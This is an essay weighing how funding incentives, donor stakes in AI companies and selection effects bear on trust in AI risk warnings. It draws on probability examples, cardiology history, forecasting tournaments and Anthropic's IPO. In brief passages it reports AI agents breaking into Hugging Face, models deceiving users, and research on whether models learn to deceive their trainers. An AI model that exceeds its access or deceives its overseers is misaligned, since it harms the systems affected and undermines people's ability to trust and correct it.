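In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to people who think AI company chiefs talk about danger to attract investors. They write that we can learn a little about how far to trust the chiefs by asking about their motives, but not much about the dangers, which would be just as real or unreal if nobody made money from discussing them. Yudkowsky and Soares have an interest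 in this conclusion because it also protects MIRI from the same suspicion, though by their own principle that doesn't make it wrong.

But they say little about the word "trust". Most people can't assess research on AI alignment for themselves, so when they hear that experts are worried, they have to decide how much that worry should count. The experts' motives matter a great deal to that decision, and a simple probability calculation shows how much.

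Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is high. She then hears a warning from an organisation that would issue one 95% of the time if the danger were high and 80% of the time if it were low. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be high in 100, and the organisation would warn in 95 of those. The danger would be low in the other 900, and the organisation would warn in 720 of those. Of the 815 warnings, 95, or about 12%, would be correct, so the warning should raise her estimate only slightly.

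Now suppose the organisation would warn 80% of the time if the danger were high, but only 20% of the time if it were low. It warns in 80 of the 100 dangerous situations and in 180 of the 900 others. Of these 260 warnings, 80 are correct, or about 31%. This organisation misses more real dangers than the other one, but she learns far more from its warning.

| | Organisation that nearly always warns | Organisation that warns more selectively |
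|---|---|---|
| Warns if the danger is high | 95% | 80% |
| Warns if the danger is low | 80% | 20% |
| Listener's estimate after a warning | about 12% | about 31% |
| Listener's estimate if it gives reassurance instead | about 3% | about 3% |

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how many times more likely it is when the danger is high than when it is low. That ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, for the first organisation and 80 to 20, or 4, for the second. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the organisation is sincere. A warning from an honest person who would worry about almost anything is as uninformative as one from someone who gives it for the money. Funders can produce the same result by choosing whom to support, even if everyone involved is sincere.

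If the critics' assumptions are correct, such warnings therefore deserve little weight. But a warning from the first organisation should still raise the listener's estimate slightly, from 10% to 12%. She would need other evidence to lower it, although many people treat a speaker's financial interest as a reason to believe the opposite of what he says. If she had started at 50% because of what she knew about AI, the same warning would raise her estimate to about 54%.

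The critics also have to defend the figure of 80%, which I have not taken from any measurement because there is none to take.

Nobody has observed how AI risk organisations would behave if AI were known to be safe, so the chance that they would still warn of danger is unknown. If that chance were 50%, the same warning would raise her estimate to 17%, and if it were 20%, to about 35%. Past behaviour offers only hints. For example, MIRI's early change of mind suggests that its founders were once capable of holding either view.

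Agreement between organisations is stronger evidence when they reach their conclusions independently. If ten organisations of the first kind each issued a warning independently, the listener's estimate would rise from 10% to about 38%, because weak pieces of evidence add up. If all ten depended on the same donor and read the same essays, so that they always warned together, their warnings would count as one and her estimate would rise only to 12%. Because funding is concentrated, the second calculation is more relevant here than in a field with many unconnected donors, although the real organisations disagree often enough to fall somewhere in between.

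Unlike a warning, reassurance lowers the listener's estimate equally whichever organisation gives it. As the last row of the table shows, the estimate falls to about 3% in both cases, because each organisation is four times as likely to give reassurance if the danger is low. The organisation that nearly always warns gives it less often, in 185 of the 1,000 situations against 740 for the more selective one. Someone who suspects the whole field of alarmism should therefore listen carefully when someone inside it, such as Kidd of MATS, reports good news about language models.

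### Evidence that listeners can check

An organisation's financial interest is a reason to discount its testimony, where the listener has only its word, but much less of a reason to discount a published experiment. If an organisation reports that a model deceived its users and releases the prompts, code and transcripts, other researchers can rerun the test. The model's behaviour won't depend on who pays them. A hostile researcher at an AI company has a strong reason to look for mistakes, and the result is more credible if she finds none.

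Published data can still mislead if the organisation leaves out the tests that found nothing. Suppose a group runs twenty independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the group publishes only a test that gave a false alarm, every number in the paper may be accurate, but a reader will wrongly conclude that the model is dangerous. Knowing how many tests the group ran is more useful to the reader than knowing who paid for them.

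Readers need even less trust to assess an argument, and Ng's statement contains a good example. He multiplied three probabilities to show how one might estimate the risk of human extinction. He gave less than 0.1% that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involves wiping out humanity, less than 1% that other AI systems would fail to identify or stop it, and less than 1% that it would gain the means to achieve its goal. The product is less than one in ten million. He called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that its assumptions were debatable, but said he believed the risk was vanishingly small.

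A reader can assess this calculation, and the objections to it, without knowing anything about the finances of Ng or his critics. The weak point is that the steps may not be independent. If one leading system went wrong because of a flaw in how companies train all of them, the others might have the same flaw and fail to stop it. Raising each of the last two figures to 50% makes the product one in 4,000, which is 2,500 times higher, though still small. Ng also supported his first figure by saying that advanced systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. That looks less reassuring now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

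### People paid to be optimistic

Anyone who discounts warnings from people paid to raise them should equally discount reassurances from people who profit from optimism about AI. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Disconnect, a technology blog, mocked him for presenting everyone else as self-interested when his own optimism would help raise the value of such companies. His firm also promoted the essay in a podcast, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), where he argued that the free market should decide AI's future. Ng founded AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI businesses. These interests don't refute either man's arguments, but people who can't assess the arguments themselves should be as wary of the two men's assurances as the men want them to be of the nonprofits' warnings.

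This example reverses the earlier one. Suppose an investor would call AI safe 95% of the time if the danger were low and 80% of the time if it were high. His assurance would lower a listener's estimate of the probability that the danger is high only from 10% to about 8.6%. Because he has a reason to keep quiet, a warning from him would raise it to about 31%, as much as a warning from the selective organisation would.

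The interests of AI company heads are less clear than an investor's, so their warnings may not be as valuable as this suggests. Andreessen and Ng both think large companies encourage fear to get regulation that would protect them from competitors. In later remarks reported by Global Venturing, Ng added that a handful of companies had hyped AI to help them raise money, for instance by claiming that it was powerful enough to take everyone's job.

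There is also evidence of companies keeping quiet about danger. If Anyone Builds It contrasts two statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, but left that threat out. Self-interest could be used to explain both the warning, as a way to seem important, and the omission, as a way to avoid strict laws. Because it can explain whatever he says, it doesn't help a listener decide whether to believe him.

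## How funding can shift opinion when everyone is sincere

A field can become more alarmed on average even if nobody in it exaggerates or changes their mind. This selection effect occurs when people who think the danger is high keep their funding and stay in the field more often than people who think it is lower.

Suppose 100 honest researchers start work in the same year, and 30 of them think the danger from AI is high. Each needs their grant renewed every year, and nobody new joins. Funders renew 90% of the worried researchers' grants and 60% of the others'. These rates are invented, but some gap could arise even if grantmakers are fair, because a reassuring result can make further tests look less urgent.

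| Years passed | Think the danger high | Do not | Share who think it high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 1 | 27 | 42 | 39% |
| 2 | 24 | 25 | 49% |
| 3 | 22 | 15 | 59% |
| 4 | 20 | 9 | 68% |
| 5 | 18 | 5 | 76% |

After five years, about 76% of those still in the field think the danger is high, although only 30 of the original 100 ever held that view. A journalist who surveyed AI risk researchers would miss most of the sceptics, because they now work on something else.

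The ratio of worried to unworried researchers grows by a factor of 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6) each year, and about 7.6 over five years. With a smaller gap in renewal rates, such as 90% and 85%, the worried share would rise from 30% to only 36% in five years.

Newcomers also slow the change, and how much depends on where they get their opinions. Suppose a new researcher replaces each one who leaves. If 30% of newcomers are worried, as in the original group, the worried share reaches 52% after five years and eventually levels off at 63%. If newcomers instead adopt the field's current mix of views, the worried share reaches 65% after five years and keeps rising towards 100%. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because many people enter AI risk work through reading groups and fellowships run by people already in it.

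AI companies could produce the opposite effect. If a company kept 60% of its worried researchers each year and 90% of the others, about 5% of those left after five years would think the danger is high. The nonprofits and the company could start with identical groups of honest people and end up with majorities that disagree about the danger.

The majority may still be right despite the selection effect. If the 30 worried researchers were right, the funders in the example removed people who were mistaken. The funders may also have had good reasons unrelated to agreement, since someone who thinks a problem is minor usually has fewer ideas for solving it. But the 76% majority is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly reflects the funders' opinion and not just the independent judgment of experts.

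### Heart drugs and industrial selection

This kind of selection probably caused many deaths in American cardiology. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how cardiologists came to prescribe drugs that killed some of their patients. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, comes before most heart attacks, so doctors hoped suppressing arrhythmias would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. His group judged drugs by whether patients died.

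Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years. Drug companies preferred to fund this method because it was cheaper and made their products look better. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the regulator should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept their funding published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. Their method became standard even among researchers without company money.

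In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply increased the chance of dying. By one estimate, they killed tens of thousands of people or more. Several company-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which suggests that they wanted to know the truth. Morganroth had also held his views before the companies hired him. Holman and Bruner argue that the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone, because they could choose people who already agreed with them.

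Holman and Bruner simulated a group of 20 researchers to show that this could happen without even unconscious bias. The researchers choose between giving patients a drug, which works 45% of the time, and leaving them untreated, which works 50% of the time. In each round, each researcher runs 50 to 100 tests of whichever option she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and her colleagues'. But each researcher's method makes the options look somewhat better or worse than they are.

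In the simulation, a company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The money pays for another 20 or 100 trials a round. This gives the recipient's colleagues more of her results to learn from, but doesn't change what she believes or how she measures success. It also makes her likely to train more newcomers. Researchers occasionally leave, and each replacement copies someone's method, with the most productive researchers most likely to be copied. In a group where everyone runs 75 trials, an extra 100 more than doubles a researcher's chance of training the next newcomer.

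The more the company spent, the less often the group settled on leaving patients untreated. The money had no effect if all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had nobody to favour. Adding a public agency that funded the most productive researchers made the result worse, since company money had already made the company's favourites more productive. The agency improved the result only if it ignored company-funded trials when choosing whom to fund.

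The model assumes that the funder already knows which way each researcher's method leans. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection*, thought this unrealistic and suspected it might be producing the result. In their simulation, a company starts knowing nothing about 100 scientists and learns by funding some of them and seeing what they find. It could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when their methods varied enough, it could lead them to the wrong answer. The company had to make half its choices at random, because otherwise it committed too early to scientists who had a lucky start. It could also fund as many scientists as it liked, which real funders can't do. A second funder that gave money at random partly offset the effect.

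The same thing could happen in AI research. Suppose one team designs tests to elicit deception from a model, and another looks for deception in ordinary conversations. The first team will probably find more of it. Both methods are legitimate, and a funder worried about deception has a sensible reason to prefer the first, just as a fire safety engineer has a reason to burn furniture in tests. But after ten years of such choices, published studies would report deception far more often than most users encounter it.

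The simulations fit AI risk work imperfectly. The simulated researchers can't allow for bias in a colleague's method, while real researchers can argue about it and often do. The simulated company also wants a particular answer whether or not it is true, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn would presumably be glad to learn that AI was safe and would probably believe good evidence that it was. But selection doesn't require a selfish funder. A donor who sincerely believes in the danger and finds worried people's proposals more convincing would have much the same effect.

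The result about the public agency matters more for this field. A second funder that judges applicants by their publications and staff will favour organisations that the first funder has already paid to publish and hire, instead of correcting the first funder's preferences. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could therefore reinforce Coefficient's choices even if its recommenders never ask what Coefficient thinks.

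### Complaints from insiders, and a study from outside

Some people close to the field have described other ways funding and belief can support each other. The blogger Ben Hoffman's *Effective Altruism is self-recommending* (2017) begins with a three-year-old whose parents gave her a sticker chart to reward good behaviour. One morning they found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting them to be proud. Hoffman thought the effective altruism movement had reached the same stage, and he also compared it with Bernie Madoff's investment fraud.

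In the part of his argument that bears on AI, he says that Open Philanthropy moved into more speculative work, whose results are harder to measure, and that its estimate of its own effectiveness rose. Its main donor largely relied on its judgement, including its assessment of itself, so the rising estimate helped sustain its funding.

Readers replied that an organisation that moves its money to work it thinks is better should raise its estimate of how much good it does. They also said that Hoffman made the donor sound like an outsider Open Philanthropy had won over, when the two had worked closely together from the start. The comparison with Madoff is also unfair because Madoff invented returns and paid old investors with new investors' money, while Tuna and Moskovitz knew they were funding uncertain work and expected no money back.

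The selection effect strengthens Hoffman's worry about self-assessment. In the worked case, a funder that wanted to check its priorities after five years might ask the 23 researchers who remained, and 76% of them would say the funder was right to take the danger seriously. The funder could easily mistake this for outside confirmation, but it would learn more from asking the 77 who had gone.

Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, made a blunter accusation in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She argued that there is money in predicting the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. One of her examples was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union funded it generously, and many people considered it a failure by 2013.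 Another was a Japanese computing programme of the 1980s. American scientists later said privately that some of their colleagues had exaggerated the threat from Japan to get more US government funding.

Taylor was also suspicious of secrecy. She described an AI organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years, but said it couldn't publish many of its reasons because they would help others build it sooner. Outsiders have no way to check such a claim. Despite her title, Taylor thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying.

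The essay drew a long argument. One early commenter complained that she called honest but biased reasoning a scam, and that someone could write a similar essay to prove bias towards almost any opinion. Another reader pointed out that several famous AI researchers were publicly saying AGI was far away. Some of them had lived through earlier collapses in AI funding and feared that more hype would bring another. She had also quoted Zachary Lipton, a professor, criticising an AI sceptic. He said she had taken his criticism out of context, and she added a note to say so.

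The argument in the reply most relevant to AI risk organisations went further than Taylor's: nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology extremely dangerous, because they sell guidance, and a technology with great opportunities and great risks is ideal for them. This is true, but it would apply equally to think tanks that study pandemics or the national debt.

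Taylor may have been right about the pressure but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. She wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI coming soon had merit. AI has since advanced much faster than most sceptics expected. About six years later, one participant in the discussion returned to say that she had badly underestimated AI's practical effects, and that its promoters had been right about the direction of progress, whatever their incentives. The forecast Taylor attacked could still fail, because its 20 years are not over. But a reader in 2019 who ignored everyone with a financial reason to expect rapid progress would have ignored many of the people who were right about it.

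In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the field from outside. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The researchers examined the field's online forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research, and its prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might learn from a forum which questions matter, win a prize for answering one, and later advise other students on what to study.

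The study gives some support to the charge that AI safety is a near-monoculture, and it describes one way newcomers could pick up the field's existing views. But it is an interpretation of four selected parts of the field, and it can't show how many people would have reached different conclusions if someone else had recruited them. It also doesn't compare AI safety with another young field. Cancer researchers and economists also train students in shared assumptions and give prizes for work that fits them, so we can't tell without a comparison whether AI safety is unusual.

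### Do funders get the conclusions they expect?

The best measurements of a funder's influence come from medicine. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, a network that collects and combines medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers, which had compared thousands of studies of drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to draw a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51).

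If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, one would therefore expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to do so. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of the others. The review did not establish whether sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product was harmless, because the estimated ratio of 1.37 had an interval from 0.64 to 2.93.

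Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the difference. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that sponsored studies do at least as well as independent ones on standard quality checks, and sometimes better. A company can get a favourable answer in ways those checks miss, for instance by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival drug or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. It can also choose researchers whose usual methods suit it. Some of the difference may even be innocent, since companies have good reason to run expensive trials on the drugs most likely to work.

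These results show that a funder's interests can be visible in a body of competent research, but they don't measure the size of that effect for AI risk organisations. A drug company sells the product being tested and knows which result would make it money, while a donor to an AI nonprofit has nothing to sell. The review is more relevant to tests that an AI company pays for on its own models.

There are no comparable measurements for AI risk work, but in 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a contest that tested its openness to disagreement. It offered $225,000 for essays on how likely it is that someone will develop AGI by 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Entrants could argue in either direction, but Open Philanthropy, which was more worried than most people, particularly wanted arguments that might change its views.

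All six winning essays gave reasons to expect AGI later or to think catastrophe less likely. One of the two first prizes, worth $50,000 each, went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish for an essay on interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich soon, or to kill everyone, they would see less point in saving and demand higher interest to lend for decades. Long-term rates were low after inflation, so investors apparently expected neither. The other first prize went to Quintin Pope. Some people fear a sudden leap in AI abilities because humans advanced so suddenly compared with other animals. Pope argued that humans advanced by passing knowledge between generations, and that AI training would not produce a similar leap.

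David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that AI systems trained by current methods have less than a 1% chance of learning to deceive their trainers by default. He thought a model would probably understand what its trainers wanted before it developed long-term goals that it had reason to hide. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for estimating the risk from comparable past events, which gave lower figures than many in the field accept. Michael Cohen and Alex Bates won the third prizes. Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe. Bates showed that most possible futures have low risk once we properly account for people's uncertainty about each step towards catastrophe.

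A funder that wanted only alarming conclusions would be unlikely to have chosen these winners. The contest is good evidence that the judges could recognise strong arguments against their own side and were willing to pay for them. But awarding the prizes didn't mean that Open Philanthropy endorsed the essays, and the contest doesn't show whether the essays changed any grants.

The prize money was also temporary and small, about 0.5% of the $46 million that Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety that year, by one count. At the LTFF's estimate of early-career pay, a first prize would support one researcher for about six months, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish shared theirs. In the worked case, a contest can bring in arguments from sceptics who have left or never joined, but only a job or a renewed grant would keep sceptics in the field.

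Forecasting tournaments offer different evidence because they compare specialists with people whose income doesn't depend on AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, ran one in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had predicted events unusually accurately in earlier contests. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

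One would expect a gap like this if worried people were more likely to enter the field and stay in it. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But one would also expect it if specialists knew something that generalists didn't. The participants spent months exchanging arguments, with rewards for persuading one another, and the two groups hardly moved closer together, so if the specialists had decisive knowledge, they failed to convey it.

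In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts whose deadlines had passed. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, while experts had given 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across all the subjects in the tournament, though, neither group was clearly more accurate.

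So superforecasters aren't a neutral standard for measuring the specialists' bias, since they made larger mistakes about AI progress despite having no financial stake. The specialists' advantage on these four questions may not extend to predicting extinction, because someone can correctly predict that AI will solve hard mathematics problems and still be wrong about whether it will kill people. The institute found that participants whose short-term predictions were more accurate were neither more nor less worried about extinction.

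More recent work suggests that the choice of experts matters. In June 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a panel of experts it surveys repeatedly. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The result can't be compared directly with the extinction figures, because the definition of AGI was demanding and an arrival date is not an estimate of danger. But it counts against the idea that AI experts always make the more dramatic forecast.

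An organisation can report a reassuring finding and keep its funding, as happened after the tournament. Open Philanthropy paid much of the cost of an institute that then reported extinction estimates far below what many other Open Philanthropy grantees believe, and it continued to fund the institute. One case can't establish a pattern, and forecasting is easier to keep neutral than advocacy, because the institute publishes participants' answers.

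### A study that would tell more

None of this evidence measures the two renewal rates that the worked case depends on. Researchers could come close to measuring them with an experiment that uses pairs of renewal applications, identical except for the main result, which would be alarming in one version and reassuring in the other. Each grantmaker would receive one version, chosen at random, and say whether they would renew the grant.

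The experiment could be fairly small if the effect were as large as in the worked case. The researchers would need about 29 judgements of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 90% and 60% with the usual test of statistical significance. Hazell's upper estimate is that 60 people do this work full-time, so one judgement from each would be enough. Detecting a gap between 90% and 85% would take about 680 judgements of each version, or about 23 per grantmaker across both versions. Grantmakers might also be more careful to be fair if they knew they were being studied, so a null result would be less convincing than a positive one.

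A slower study would follow real applicants. Before each funding decision, applicants would estimate how likely an AI catastrophe was, and the funder wouldn't see their answers. Independent reviewers would score the quality of their past work with the names and conclusions removed. If worried applicants got more renewals than unworried ones with the same scores, that would be direct evidence of a selection effect. The difference might still have a good explanation, such as worried applicants proposing more useful projects, so the reviewers would need to score the proposals as well.

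To see whether funding also changes people's minds, the researchers would keep surveying everyone for about five years, including those who were refused and left. The fairest comparison would be between applicants who only just succeeded and those who only just failed. At the former LTFF, for example, where the pass mark was at one point 2.9, an applicant with an average score of 3.0 was probably much like one with 2.8. If the successful applicants became more worried over the next few years and the others didn't, the likely cause would be the grant or the job it paid for.

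Small funds have too few borderline cases for this to work quickly. Coefficient makes most of the grants, so a study with its cooperation could cover much of the field. Sceptics would believe the result only if someone else paid for the study and ran it.

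## Donors who hold a stake in AI companies

Several of the largest donors to AI risk work have also invested in AI companies, so their grantees' findings could affect the value of the donors' shares. This is a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as money, could sway a judgement that should rest on other grounds. A conflict of interest can exist without bias. A judge who owns shares in a company has one when that company appears in her court, even if she would rule the same way without the shares. Showing that she is biased takes further evidence, such as a series of rulings that other judges would not have made on the same facts. Critics of AI risk donors often treat proof of a conflict as proof of bias.

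### From OpenAI's board to Anthropic's shares

Donors to the field were investing in AI companies before Anthropic existed. Peter Thiel had backed both MIRI and DeepMind. In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so the grant gave Open Philanthropy no shares, but Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined OpenAI's board. When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI.

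OpenAI had other rich backers, including Musk, and would probably have found the money elsewhere, which weakens critics' claim that the grant sped up dangerous work. Defenders say the grant bought influence over safety. In the one real test of that claim, a place on the board gave little influence once employees and investors opposed the directors. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

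By then the Amodeis had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. Moskovitz also invested early. Karnofsky, by then married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined its technical staff in January 2025. Transformer reports that he led a rewrite of the company's safety policy the following year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had directly influenced Coefficient's grants, but complained that no mechanism exists to prevent it. The essay should be read with some care, because it mistakenly gives the $336 million that Coefficient spent on AI as its total for all causes.

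In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit they have not named. A spokesperson said they wanted to avoid profiting personally, according to an Associated Press report published by KSL. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* notes that *Forbes* has put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock market listing, a 0.8% stake would be worth about $12 billion, 29 times what Coefficient gave to AI risk work in 2025.

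The couple can no longer spend the shares on themselves, which removes the most obvious form of the conflict. But people who plan to give shares away still want the price to rise, because the shares will then pay for more of the work they believe in. Coefficient's staff have a similar interest if the shares eventually add to the money they direct.

### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and that the price closed at $97.17 on the first day. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia brought the total to more than $107 billion. The seven founders sold over 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

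All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which KSL values at $112 billion at the offer price. In February, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, the pledge was worth $37.8 billion, the figure included in the Bull Moose Project's total. If 1% of the $112 billion went to AI risk organisations, it would be about twice what the field's main funders gave in 2025. But the pledge doesn't specify recipients. The US Treasury secretary says at least one founder will give to an American savings scheme for children, and poverty and animal welfare charities are also hoping for money.

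Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. Its 5,300 employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. This money therefore can't have paid for past warnings about AI, though some organisations may already be choosing their words with future donors in mind.

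Even with the pledges, the founders have a reason to care about the share price when they make decisions about safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a social mission. A separate trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to hold back a powerful model for more tests. A founder who wanted to release the model might sincerely believe that doing so would protect billions of dollars for charity.

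### Profiting from alarm, or protecting the company

Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, thinks the donors and Anthropic profit from fear. In a September 2026 post on X, he wrote that Anthropic had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off" (Bass, 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Bass argues that the rising value of Anthropic's shares funds charities that frighten the public. The fear, he says, makes Anthropic's models look more impressive and creates demand for regulation and for safety evaluators, which the same money also supports.

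Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, makes nearly the opposite complaint. Her organisation campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and Transformer reports that she has accused Coefficient of not funding it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, which Coefficient funds, calls it reasonable to suspect that PauseAI and MIRI will get little of the money from Anthropic's shares. It also quotes a forum user's prediction that donors inside the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

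If Bass is right, we should expect donors with a stake in Anthropic to fund campaigns that raise alarm effectively, including calls for a halt so long as nobody is likely to act on them. We should also expect them to support lobbyists for strict rules that Anthropic could satisfy more easily than its rivals. If Elmore is right, we should expect these donors to give nothing to groups that want to stop Anthropic's work, however good those groups are at campaigning, and to give generously to groups that work alongside the company.

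Published grants offer a rough check, for example those to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and tests models' abilities. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists four Coefficient grants between April 2025 and October 2026, totalling $34.6 million.

| Organisation | Prediction if donors profit from alarm | Prediction if donors protect Anthropic | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US, which wants a halt | Some money | Nothing | Nothing from Coefficient, according to Elmore |
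| MIRI, which wants a halt | Some money | Nothing | $15.9M in total from Open Philanthropy; $1.6M recommended by SFF in 2025 |
| Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for binding rules | Generous support | Little | Refusals from Coefficient, Longview and the LTFF |
| Epoch AI, which publishes data | Little | No objection | $34.6M from Coefficient in 19 months |
| Redwood Research, which works with AI companies | Some money | Generous support | $36M from Coefficient in November 2025 |

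Bass's theory fits Coefficient's funding decisions poorly. Coefficient let a lobbying group for AI regulation run out of money and gave tens of millions to an organisation that mostly publishes measurements. Bass could answer that data showing rapid progress also helps Anthropic's share price, but then it is hard to think of a grant that would count against his theory.

Elmore's charge fits Coefficient's record better, though the grants to MIRI are the main evidence against it. Open Philanthropy made the largest of these before Anthropic existed, so they are weak evidence of what it would do with a stake in the company. SFF's 2025 recommendation is better evidence, because the money was Tallinn's, and a donor can evidently own part of the company and still fund its opponents. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first large funding round and could have adjusted the result, yet $1.6 million went to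 an organisation that wants to stop the work Anthropic does.

Another explanation for Coefficient's preferences is that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were already more optimistic than MIRI by about 2015, six years before Anthropic's founding. A funder with those views would choose researchers who work with AI companies over campaigners who want to shut them down, whether or not its money came from shares. Coefficient may also doubt that PauseAI's methods work, as it doubted the Center for AI Policy's political skills. Elmore would have a stronger case if Coefficient had supported groups like hers until the shares became valuable and then dropped them.

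It also isn't clear that regulation would raise Anthropic's value. Licensing rules might keep out smaller rivals, but a law that made companies delay dangerous models would reduce Anthropic's sales. The policies Anthropic asks for are better evidence for Bass. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked federal bill drafted by the company would have overridden significant parts of state law. When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic over the bill, Amodei pointed to decisions that had hurt the company's business, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations, including some the public couldn't see, forced several of these decisions.

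### METR as the hard case

These suspicions matter most for METR, because Anthropic has invited it to check the company's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no Anthropic equity and should not depend on the company financially or operationally.

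METR says it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from an AI company. METR's *Featured Research* states that it also takes no payment for its risk assessments. Its first institutional-scale funding was about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *Updates*, it announced in August 2026 that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Protos doubled this to give "annualized" commitments of $142 million, which is misleading because METR may not raise the same amount again and donors may have promised to pay the $71 million over several years.

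METR also refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes described an earlier, looser rule that allowed such gifts if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding. The stricter rule may prove expensive. If Anthropic's employees gave METR a thousandth of their shares, it would receive $232 million, more than three times its new commitments.

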